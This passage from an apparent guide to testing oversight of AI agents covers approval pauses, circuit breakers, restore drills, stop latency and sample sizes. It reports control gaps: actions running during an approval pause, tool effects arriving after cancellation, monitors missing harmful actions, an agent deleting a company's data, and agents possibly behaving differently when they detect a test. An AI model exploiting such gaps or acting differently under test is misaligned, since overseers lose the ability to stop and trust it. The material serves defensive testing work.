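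Khan tested six popular frameworks for building agents. Five could pause an action for approval before it ran, but all five let another action in the same step run during the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, this happened to all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request and to none of the 694 that came later. When real models used the frameworks for tasks written to provoke the problem, actions ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so ordinary use may not reveal the problem. Khan leaves open whether the behaviour is a bug or a deliberate design, but an operator who expects "pause" to stop everything needs to know about it.

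To test the breaker's trip and reset, the operator feeds it enough artificial denials to trip it while a slow but harmless action is in progress. The drill passes if nothing takes effect after the stop. Khan found at least one configuration in each of the six frameworks where a tool's effect arrived after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Often the tool was running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not reach.

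The reset needs its own test, because restarted work may repeat what the agent has already done. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and repeated requests into a system that carries out agents' actions on a test database. Three simple versions of the system each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials. The full version repeated none. It kept a permanent record of each action and gave it an identifier so that the database could ignore duplicates.

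Xu switched off the part of the full version that queries the database about unfinished actions after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action took effect, the system could not determine whether it had taken place. A reset drill should therefore include an action that succeeds just before the breaker trips, and the operator should be able to confirm afterwards that it succeeded. With the extra protection, Xu's system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version.

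In a restore drill, someone restores the latest backup to a separate machine, opens the application and looks for a record created the day before. This tests whether the backup is complete and whether the person on duty has the passwords, and it shows how long recovery takes. After the deletion at PocketOS, Jer Crane believed his newest usable copy was three months old. If he had run a restore every month, he would have known beforehand which backups he could reach himself. The drill can also check that the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup.

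### What to measure

The most important measurement is the time from the proposal of a harmful action to the confirmed stop. It should end with the last effect in the affected service's own records, because the harness may report a stop too early. An invented drill of a circuit breaker shows the difference:

| Event | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|
| Monitor flags the action | 20 seconds |
| Alert reaches the reviewer's phone | 1 minute |
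| Reviewer opens the alert | 7 minutes |
| Reviewer orders a stop | 10 minutes |
| Harness reports that the agent has stopped | 10 minutes 5 seconds |
| Last effect in the service's records | 12 minutes |

The answer is 12 minutes, so the breaker can prevent only harm that takes longer than that. The intermediate times show which steps could be shortened. A faster monitor would save at most 20 seconds here, while a louder alert might save six minutes. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, too, most of the delay came after the alert. The slowest drills deserve more attention than the average, because a breaker that usually takes two minutes but sometimes takes an hour can't be relied on to prevent harm that occurs within half an hour.

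A drill should also record whether the intended fault occurred. Otherwise, an operator may credit the system with surviving a fault that never took place. In Xu's first experiment, one test was supposed to lose or delay the database's reply, but the records did not directly show which had happened, so Xu had to run a second set of trials with better records.

Test results need to be broken down by type of harm, because a good overall detection rate can hide a poor one for violations that could injure somebody. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor for robots detected 61.3% of violations overall but only 24.8% of those involving a person too close to the robot.

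The drills also provide the failure rate, λ, for the proof-test formula. If monthly tests find three silent faults in two years, λ is about 1.5 a year, and the path is broken about 6% of the time. Weekly tests would reduce that to about 1.4%.

### How many cases are enough

A measured error rate is an estimate from a limited number of cases. Auto mode missed nine of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test, a rate of 17% with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Nine or more misses would occur in about 4% of such tests if the true rate were 9%, and nine or fewer would occur in about 3% if it were 30%. Both rates are barely compatible with the result, and rates between them fit better. The false-positive rate of 0.4% is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 calls.

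Even a perfect score leaves room for error. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

No misses in 52 cases would show only that the miss rate is probably below 6%. A gate must catch about 300 out of 300 harmful actions to support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%. Khan makes the same point about a problem that occurs in 3% of runs, which a test of 100 runs has about a 5% chance of missing.

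Comparing two versions of a gate takes still more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 17% to 10%, an operator needs to test each version on roughly 370 harmful actions. Testing both versions on the same actions usually reduces the number needed.

These calculations assume independent cases, but test suites often contain many near-copies. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, using only 42 distinct proposals from the models. Such repetition is useful for studying crashes at different moments, but it would be much weaker evidence of how a gate handles new requests, because 1,000 rewordings of one deletion may all succeed or fail together.

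Drills that involve people happen too rarely to give a precise failure rate. After 12 successful monthly drills, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 22%. The operator can run the automatic parts hundreds of times on a copy of the system and keep the monthly drill for what the copy can't test, such as whether anyone answers the phone.

### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Knight's programmers broke Power Peg, a function nobody used, by moving a counter, a change that seemed unrelated to it. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring a retest could have revealed the fault in 2005.

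Changing the agent's model can weaken a system even if its code stays the same. Weng and colleagues couldn't trigger 22 of the 60 faults they tested, in 15 cases because the model or its provider's safety system declined to produce the harmful output. A different model might produce it. Rules that were accurate for one model may also need adjusting for the next. Reddy and colleagues, whose baggage rule was right in only 5% of its blocks, suggest tuning some of their gates for each model.

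In Khan's tests, some Python frameworks stopped a cancelled tool cleanly when it was written in one style but failed to stop the same tool when it ran on a separate thread. Rewriting a tool can therefore disable part of the breaker, even if the breaker's own code hasn't changed.

Repeating everything after every edit would take too long, so an operator might match the tests to the change:

| What changed | Tests to repeat first |
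|---|---|
| The agent's model | Log-only running, replay of incidents |
| The model inside the gate | Replay of incidents, false-positive rate, timeout |
| A tool | Readiness check through that tool, breaker trip |
| The policy or a rule | Replay of incidents and of ordinary work |
| Reviewers or their rota | Seeded cases, absent reviewer |
| Servers, passwords or storage | Readiness check, breaker trip, restore |

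A provider may update a hosted model without the operator doing anything. If the provider offers fixed versions, requesting one lets the operator schedule and test the update. Tests at regular intervals are still necessary to catch changes that nobody reports, such as an expired password.

### The risk of drills on live systems

A drill can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In October 2011, ten months before its major trading loss, Knight held a disaster-recovery test over a weekend. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still generating price quotes from the test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the desk's quoting system to stop quoting after a trade.

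The objection is a good reason to run most drills on a copy of the system. An operator can crash the gate or rehearse a half-finished database migration there without endangering customers' data. But a copy usually has its own passwords, alert settings and storage, and the live system's are among the things most likely to be wrong. Some tests therefore have to run on the live system, with a limit on the damage they can do. The operator can use an account that holds no customer data, trip the breaker for one session before trying it on the whole fleet, and name someone who can end the drill at once.

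Everything artificial added for a drill also needs a label that remains after the drill ends. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) attaches a header to each response that its fault injector alters. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected steps in the system's trace. Such labels let an operator search for leftover test material before normal work resumes, which Knight had no mechanism to do in 2011. The labels should be hidden from the agent and the reviewers during the drill, since either might behave differently if they knew it was a test.
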